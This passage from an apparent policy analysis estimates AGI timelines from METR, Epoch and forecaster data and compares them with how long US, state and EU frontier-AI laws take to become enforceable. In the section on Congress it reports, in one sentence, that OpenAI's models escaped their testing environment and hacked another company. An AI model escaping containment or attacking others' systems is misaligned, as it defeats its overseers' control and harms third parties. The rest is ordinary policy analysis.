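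The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current growth rate, that would move the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only a little over four months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. For policymakers, an error in the growth rate would matter much more.

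Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Models' time horizons therefore rose from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so recent growth is a better guide than the early part of the trend.

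Forecasts based on these numbers have also been unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had expected a horizon of roughly 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she concluded that this was too low, because by February Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is very close to her original forecast. The new tasks are harder, so this is not a fair test of her revision, but it does show how easily a few months of fast progress can make a good forecast seem too low.

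### Messy work and Epoch's index

Most office work doesn't have checkable answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points to METR's early analysis of messiness, in which no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software and found that time horizons for operating a computer by its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That was in April, several generations of models ago, so the figure is probably out of date.

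METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing good tests is an ordinary part of AI research, so the first result shows a real gap in the models' abilities.

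Epoch AI, a research group, tracks progress more broadly. Its Capabilities Index uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as METR but estimates each benchmark's difficulty instead of using human time. Each model gets the score that best fits its results across all the benchmarks. According to Epoch, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reports a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of five points in 67 days. At that pace, the best score would rise by about 27 points a year, but one jump between two companies' models is weak evidence of a new rate.

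Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic problem. Nobody has shown that each point on an AI index represents the same amount of ability, the way each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. If points near 170 represent less ability than points near 130, steady improvement will look like acceleration. This doesn't affect the ranking of models, but it could undermine claims that progress has doubled in speed.

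### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most influential claim of that kind came from METR in November. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. It reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

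According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

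The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. If AGI was eight years away at the old pace, a sustained doubling of that pace would make it four years away, a factor of 1.4 would make it 5.7, and a factor of 1.1 would make it 7.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily narrow the range. METR's team did see that evidence, which gives its assessment some weight, but thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

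OpenAI's figures are more open and less dramatic. In a September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in its researchers' code and experiments. In November it published success rates for its agents on real internal work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

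A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a bigger gap at 80% reliability. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data through Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's central estimates work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

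Naam's comparison is probably too harsh at 80%, because real work includes tasks that are badly specified or impossible. He answers this objection in an addendum. If nobody could complete 15% of tasks, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and a very capable system could fall short. The gap at 50% is harder to explain this way.

Google DeepMind has given mixed reports on whether AI is speeding up its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the lab saw no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and organizational investment. In an interview published on November 29, the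 executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's headline connects his remark to faster Gemini releases, so he may have meant that new models ship sooner, not that AI improves more each year. If he did mean larger yearly improvements, the lab changed its assessment within two months without publishing new measurements comparable to October's.

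Taken together, the evidence makes some speed-up very likely at Anthropic and plausible elsewhere. A doubling across the industry is still unproven.

### Forecasters

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, combines many users' predictions and scores their accuracy. To count as AGI in its main question, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against expert questioners, assemble a model car from instructions, and do very well on tests of knowledge and programming. The model car makes this standard harder to meet than OpenAI's definition, which doesn't specify any physical task. According to Todd, forecasters in December 2024 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, whereas in 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. Most of the shift to shorter forecasts therefore came before any of the 2026 evidence appeared.

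Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Superhuman AI is a higher bar than AGI on most definitions, so Sentinel's forecast is more aggressive relative to Hassabis's (October 2028 to October 2029) than the dates alone suggest.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid takeover by AI research systems, has shortened its timelines even more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as one that a company would keep, even if it had to fire all its human researchers, rather than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the authors now think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance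 that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's Anthropic assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to imply that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They then got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 using simple extrapolations from the recent rate of progress, from staff's estimates of their own productivity and from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Their full model gave February 2027.

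That February date deserves the least trust. To get it, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7. When something happens that a model rated very unlikely, the simulations that match it are the model's most extreme ones, and it may be wiser to conclude that the model is wrong. They partly agree, since they spend part of the post looking for the model's mistakes, and adding a second data point from May made the predictions slower.

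The AI Futures Project's forecasting record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median date for AI that beats top experts moved from 2031 to 2035. By April 2026 the group's forecasts were moving earlier again, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. To its credit, the group publishes and explains these reversals, but forecasts that change by years within months are not precise to the year.

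Sentinel, the AI Futures Project and METR should not count as three independent sources. The AI Futures forecast relies on METR's report, which relies on data that Anthropic supplied and redacted, and forecasters read one another's work. If METR's factor of two turns out to be 1.2, several recent forecasts will shift to later dates together.

### From a rising trend to AGI

People who argue from benchmarks to AGI usually extend METR's time-horizon trend until the tasks are as long as real projects. From a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, models would need 2.6 doublings to reach one working month (about 167 hours) and 6.2 to reach one working year (2,000 hours). At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach these horizons around September 2027 and the autumn of 2028. At the older rate of seven months, the dates would be mid-2028 and mid-2030.

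If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on the tests, as Naam's comparison suggests, but grow at the same rate, it takes five more doublings to reach tasks as long as a working year. That would happen in spring 2030 at the fast rate, about three and a half years from now, and in mid-2033 at the slow one. To defend a date in the 2040s, a critic must therefore also show that ability on real work is growing much more slowly. Naam argues that it is, based on OpenAI's figures for June to October, but four months is a short period.

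It isn't clear that any time horizon amounts to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that they don't know what horizon an AI would need to replace all of a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A year of human work involves learning from colleagues and noticing when the goal is wrong, and well-specified tasks may not test either. Under a definition as strict as Hassabis's, success at year-long software projects wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show that an AI can come up with original ideas.

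The rate could also fall. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that horizons were growing tenfold a year and suggests a median of three years to AGI at that pace. But it predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been rapidly shifting computing power into reinforcement learning and can't keep doing so once reinforcement learning uses a large share of the total. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

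AI research done by AI could instead speed up progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second step is the weak point, since researchers also need computing power for experiments, and extra labour can't replace it indefinitely. He thinks that a doubling of speed without hitting this limit rules out the most pessimistic views of the bottleneck, but not the view that it takes effect later.

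Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how large each improvement is compared with the one before. If each is 60% as large as the last, the gains shrink and eventually total 2.5 times the first. If each is at least as large as the last, progress continues until something else stops it. Davidson therefore updates strongly toward AI research being automated soon, but only moderately toward an explosion afterward. Automated AI research would matter to governments even without an explosion.

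### Dates a careful outsider could defend

AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the work people do at a computer as well as a skilled professional. This is stricter than a literal reading of OpenAI's definition and looser than Hassabis's. The first three rows of the table give the probability of AGI by each date under three views of the evidence. The last three rows combine those probabilities with different weights. All the probabilities are judgments, but the early ones in the first row follow the middle of the AI Futures range, and those in the second row follow the slower extrapolations above.

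| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research is already speeding itself up strongly | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Test trends continue, and real work follows later | 5% | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Progress stalls, or an essential ability stays missing | 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Weights of 25%, 50% and 25% | 15% | 31% | 53% | 74% |
| Weights of 50%, 40% and 10% | 27% | 48% | 68% | 85% |
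| Weights of 10%, 50% and 40% | 8% | 19% | 41% | 64% |

The middle set of weights gives a 50% chance of AGI by about autumn 2030. A reader who trusts METR's Anthropic findings would move that date to early 2029, and one who thinks the tests are a poor measure of real work would move it to the end of 2032. A careful outsider could defend any median in that range. A probability below about 5% for the end of 2027 would be hard to defend because it would mean ignoring most of what happened in 2026. One above 50% would also be hard to defend, since it would rest almost entirely on evidence that the public can't inspect.

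The gap between insiders and these forecasters has narrowed a great deal since 2023, mostly because outsiders' forecasts have changed. In 2023, Hassabis thought AGI might be less than a decade away, while the surveyed researchers gave a median of 2047, a difference of at least 14 years. The gap is now perhaps one to three years, and the AI Futures Project expects AI that outperforms experts sooner than Hassabis expects AGI.

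They were still right to resist the earliest dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave powerful AI only about a 6% chance of arriving by then. Early 2027 is now a few weeks away, and no public model fits the description. The narrowing may not extend to the wider research community. The academics who doubted in early 2025 that current methods would lead to AGI may have changed their minds since, but it would take a new survey to find out.

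## How long the United States takes to make binding AI rules

Congress has not yet passed a binding safety law for frontier developers. If it takes up a bill in January 2027, the bill's main duties could become enforceable in spring 2028 if almost everything goes well, or in summer 2029 at a more ordinary pace. This leaves little margin, since careful outsiders can defend a median date for AGI anywhere from early 2029 to the end of 2032. States have acted faster, mostly by requiring less of companies.

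### From introduction to signature

After a member introduces a federal bill, the House or Senate refers it to one or more committees. A committee may hold hearings, amend the text at a meeting known as a markup, and vote to send it to the full chamber. The chamber's leaders then decide whether to bring it to the floor. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it. If a bill hasn't passed when the two-year Congress ends, it expires and has to be reintroduced in the next one.

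Few of these steps take long in themselves, so the time from introduction to signature depends mainly on how much the people in charge want the bill. A committee chair, for example, can usually hold a markup within days or leave the bill in committee until it dies.

The two minor acts on staff training and flood forecasting took 445 and 664 days. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, was first introduced in June 2024. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and President Trump signed it that May, much faster than the other two acts. Websites then had until May 2026 to set up a system for removing images. The whole process took 23 months, even though only two members of the House voted against the bill. A related bill, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate on January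 13, 2026, but Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed no further progress by June.

All such figures make Congress look faster than it is, because they leave out the bills that never pass. In recent Congresses, only a few percent of bills have become law.

### Rulemaking and the courts

For *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, timed 16 rules that agencies issued between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Towns (2009), the congressman who requested the study, gave averages of about one year for the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half for the Environmental Protection Agency and seven for the Food and Drug Administration. GAO picked four rules from each of four agencies, so the average for the fourth, the Department of Transportation,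 must have been about two and a half years.

GAO warned that its sample of 16 rules was not representative. Without the slowest rule, the average falls to about 3.3 years. On the other hand, the study covered only rules that agencies had finished.

Other studies report shorter times, partly because they start counting later or include simpler rules. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study by Public Citizen, a consumer group, that counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda. Economically significant rules took about two and a half years, or more than four if the agency first asked the public for advice on what to propose. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months across agencies. Cato argues that slowness is a problem at particular agencies, such as the workplace safety agency, whose four rules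 took an average of a decade from proposal to completion.

A frontier AI rule could be quick to make because it would affect only a handful of companies, and they already publish much of what it would require. But the process could be slow because those companies can afford good lawyers, the agency would be new to the subject, and the White House would probably review the draft. According to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*, that review typically lasts 60 days but may take 120 or longer.

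Congress can set deadlines for rules, but agencies often miss them. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the Federal Aviation Administration met legislative requirements in half or fewer of its rulemakings. The leading AI bill in the House would give a new official 180 days to write several sets of rules, about half the time the fastest rule in GAO's 2009 study took.

Companies can also challenge a finished rule in court. *Ossification's Demise* repeats two commonly cited claims, that companies and others challenge 80% of the EPA's rules and that courts strike down agency rules in 30% to 50% of cases. Together, these would mean that between a quarter and two-fifths of the EPA's rules fail. That is probably too pessimistic for AI, because the figures are decades old and the 80% comes from a remark by a former head of the EPA. A lawsuit doesn't suspend a rule unless a judge orders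 it, so many challenged rules still take effect on time. However, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so basing rules on vaguely worded laws is riskier.

### Federal AI bills since 2023

Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a plan for a licensing body. A bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held closed forums with executives and researchers. Its 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but there was little follow-up, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

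Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models before release. The senators were still asking for a vote a year later.

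Congress devoted much of its effort to preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it that July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed later that year. Republicans who favoured preemption then had to offer federal rules in exchange, and Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan eventually agreed, and said the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her that a bill was needed.

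The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 4, 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported objections from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the parts on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, called that pace fast for Congress on any subject.

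The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers would have to publish a report on each model's uses and risks by the time they release it. "Large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year. "Very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would need continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier. Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

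The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, says that the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not impose new duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The summary mentions no three-year limit on this preemption.

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Unless Congress acts quickly to pass it in December, which is very unlikely, it will expire along with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

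### Why Congress did not move in September 2026

In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for more government oversight of AI. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Five days later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their safety bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that by September 28, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

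The next day, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar told reporters that their own talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the parties had not agreed on a text, so any markup would have to wait until after the election.

Slow procedure explains little of this delay. ABC News points out that Congress and the White House acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2008, Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's request. Spending money quickly is easier than writing rules for an industry quickly, but the bank rescue shows that hearings, markups and votes don't have to take long.

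*The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) argued in mid-September for compulsory incident reports, guaranteed access for independent auditors and binding standards for risky internal testing. Carson leads an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The FRONTIER Act already covered much of what Carson proposed. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and licensed verifiers would examine the internal use of models as well as public releases.

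The FRONTIER Act lacked the support of the people who decide which bills get a vote. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him, so even instant committee action would have made no difference. That month Trump settled for an executive order and a voluntary accord with the companies. If Trump and Johnson had backed the bill, it could probably have passed the House by the end of the year.

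Cruz and Klobuchar both said they wanted a bill, so disagreement held the Senate back more than lack of interest did. Preemption was the hardest part of the earlier negotiations, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have also often blocked AI legislation. The election made compromise less urgent, because each party could hope for a stronger position after November.

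"We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive. If he is right, faster AI progress could also speed up lawmaking, because it makes a frightening incident more likely, and such an incident could get a bill through Congress in weeks. But one happened in July, when OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and hacked another company. Representative Erin Houchin cited it as a reason to pass the FRONTIER Act (Representative Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Two months later Congress still hadn't voted, so it may take a very bad incident to speed up lawmaking.

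### What the midterms change

In November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. When they take over in January 2027, they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, so a bill like the FRONTIER Act will no longer need Johnson's permission to reach the House floor. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026).

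If Democrats held 56 Senate seats, an AI bill would still need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate, and 11 to reach the 67 required to override a veto. Getting four looks achievable, since Hawley and Cruz both want some kind of AI law. Overriding a veto would be much harder, and would also take a two-thirds majority in the House. The outcome depends heavily on whether Trump would sign a bill he didn't ask for, and he may be more willing if it preempts state laws.

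Democrats also have to agree among themselves. In his letter, John Hickenlooper asked for a plan on the new leader's first day, suggested a select committee on AI, and raised the possibility of banning recursive self-improvement. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and legal liability for developers. Van Hollen also proposed a joint committee of both chambers. A new committee would take months to appoint and staff, and it would slow Congress down if leaders held back bills until it reported. Stricter duties may also lose Republican votes, so the larger majority could produce a more ambitious bill with no better chance of passing.

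Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, so the public is not the obstacle to binding rules. But the question was about guardrails in general, and the result doesn't show whether people would accept slower products or weaker state laws in return. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) forecasts that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state rules but could bring a federal standard.

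### What the states gave up for speed

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in under seven months, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its replacement, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both became law the following year.

| Bill | Introduced | Passed | Governor's decision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | February 2024 | August 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never |
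| SB 53, California | January 2025 | September 2025 | Signed, September 2025 | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | March 2025 | June 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have required developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have sued a company that broke these rules. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he asked a group of experts for advice.

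SB 53 followed much of that advice. It mainly requires developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* defines as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not punish whistleblowers. The law has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory yearly audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model, and a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

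California's SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. Its main transparency duties were added to the bill only in July 2025, so they went from draft to binding law in under six months. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, however, California took 23 months, and the resulting law was weaker than SB 1047 despite the extra year.

New York made similar concessions later in the process. As passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, legislators dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's. Even the weakened law gave companies until January 2027 to comply,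 22 months after the bill was introduced.

Illinois's SB 315 is a third law of this kind. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act said their preemption clause was aimed at SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The states saved time by writing the duties into the statutes themselves. California's attorney general could enforce SB 53 as soon as it took effect, without waiting for an agency to write rules. This works well for requirements to publish documents and report incidents, but a testing standard needs technical detail that most legislators can't supply. The laws also have effects beyond the three states, because most leading American developers are based in California and are unlikely to write a separate safety plan for each state.

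### A federal bill introduced in January 2027

Suppose a member of the new Congress introduces a bill in mid-January 2027 with the FRONTIER Act's duties and deadlines. The table shows when each part could take effect.

| Milestone | Fast | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| President signs; reports on new models become compulsory | May 2027 | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Risk plans and yearly audits become enforceable | May 2028 | July 2029 | July 2032 |
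| Agency has valid rules for licensing verifiers | November 2027 | January 2030 | July 2034 |
| Agency licenses the first verifier | February 2028 | July 2030 | July 2035 |
| Independent verification becomes enforceable | February 2029 | July 2031 | July 2036 |

Passage takes four months in the fast case, as it did for the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. In the typical case it takes 18 months, midway between the times for the two minor acts. In the slow case the bill expires when the Congress ends in January 2029, new sponsors reintroduce it that month, and it passes 18 months later. The typical case is typical only of bills that pass, and this one could easily fail.

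The statute sets no delay for the requirement to publish a report with each new model, so that requirement would seem to apply on signing. Large developers would get a year to publish their risk plans and hire an auditor, whether or not the agency had finished its rules. In the slow case, companies argue that compulsory publication violates their freedom of speech, and a court blocks the duties for another year.

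The fast case for rulemaking assumes that the agency meets its 180-day deadline. In the typical case, the agency takes five months to hire staff and draft a proposal, then 13 months, Cato's median, to finish the rule. In the slow case, the agency takes the two and a half years that Public Citizen found, a court strikes down the rule, and a rewrite takes another 18 months. The slow case totals four years, which matches GAO's average.

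Verifiers must apply for a licence and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The three cases allow three, six and 12 months for licensing. The bill then gives very large developers a year after the first licence is issued to hire a verifier, even if everyone is ready sooner.

Under the middle set of weights for AGI timelines, the chance that AGI arrives before the risk plans and audits become enforceable is about 21% in the fast case, 37% in the typical case and 60% in the slow case. The chance that it arrives before independent verification is about 32% in the fast case, about 55% in the typical case and well over 70% in the slow case.

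Faster passage would shorten the wait most. In the typical case, passage takes 18 of the 30 months before risk plans become enforceable, and the statute's one-year grace period takes the other 12. For independent verification, Congress could save nearly as much time by shortening the rulemaking and the year after the first licence. For example, it could write basic licensing criteria into the law or let the agency approve verifiers provisionally.

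Enforcement also depends on someone being willing to sue. The US attorney general answers to the president, so an administration that disliked the law could choose not to sue. State attorneys general could also sue, but only after opting in under the agency's regulations. The bill sets no deadline for the agency to write those regulations, and an unwilling administration might never write them.

Preemption could also create a gap. If it took effect on signing, states would in the typical case lose their power to require audits of frontier developers in July 2028. The federal audit duty would start a year later and independent verification three years later. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one applies.

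## How long the European Union, Britain, China and treaty negotiations take

On August 2, 2026, the European Union gained the power to fine frontier developers that fail to manage the risks of their models, more than five years after it proposed the law. Britain has promised an AI law since 2024 but hasn't published a bill. China often writes narrow rules within months, though it has been preparing a general AI law since at least 2023. Major treaties on dangerous technologies have taken roughly 10 to 25 years from the first warnings to entry into force.

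### The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while running for president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text.

The proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and left most others alone. This worked badly for a model that can do all of these things. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the Council had only a sketchy passage on general-purpose AI, and it adopted its position six days later. Parliament hadn't voted yet, so it was able to add duties for developers of such models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy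 pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding duties, and the talks nearly collapsed.

European Union negotiators reached a deal on December 9, 2023. The final text, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

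The table compares dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with METR's time horizons. The last two rows extrapolate from November's 27-hour horizon, using a doubling time of seven months for the low figure and 3.6 months for the high one.

| Step | Date | Months since proposal | Longest tasks the best public models could do half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
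| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 | Seconds |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 | Well under half an hour |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 45 | Under an hour |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 | About two hours |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk uses apply | December 2027 | 79 | 90 to 300 hours |
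| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | August 2028 | 87 | 200 to 1,400 hours |

When the Commission proposed the Act, the best-known model was GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs but very little working code.

Negotiations took just under 32 of the 63 months between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and enforcement of its duties on general-purpose models. After the deal, translation, legal checks and final votes took almost eight months. Companies then had a year to prepare, and for another year the duties applied but the Commission couldn't enforce them. The duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release and became enforceable after 44, even though the bill was already being negotiated at the time of the release.

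The EU still began enforcement before AGI arrived on almost any definition of AGI. Even by Brockman's reckoning, it was 32 days early. The EU had started work in 2021, for reasons that had little to do with AGI, and was able to add general-purpose models to a bill already in progress. It can't count on having such a bill next time. If the Commission proposed a new law on AGI in January 2027 and it moved at the AI Act's pace, enforcement would begin in April 2032. Under the middle set of weights for AGI timelines, there is about a 58% chance that AGI would arrive before then.

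### What the Commission can now enforce

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it held with developers during the year before its powers began.

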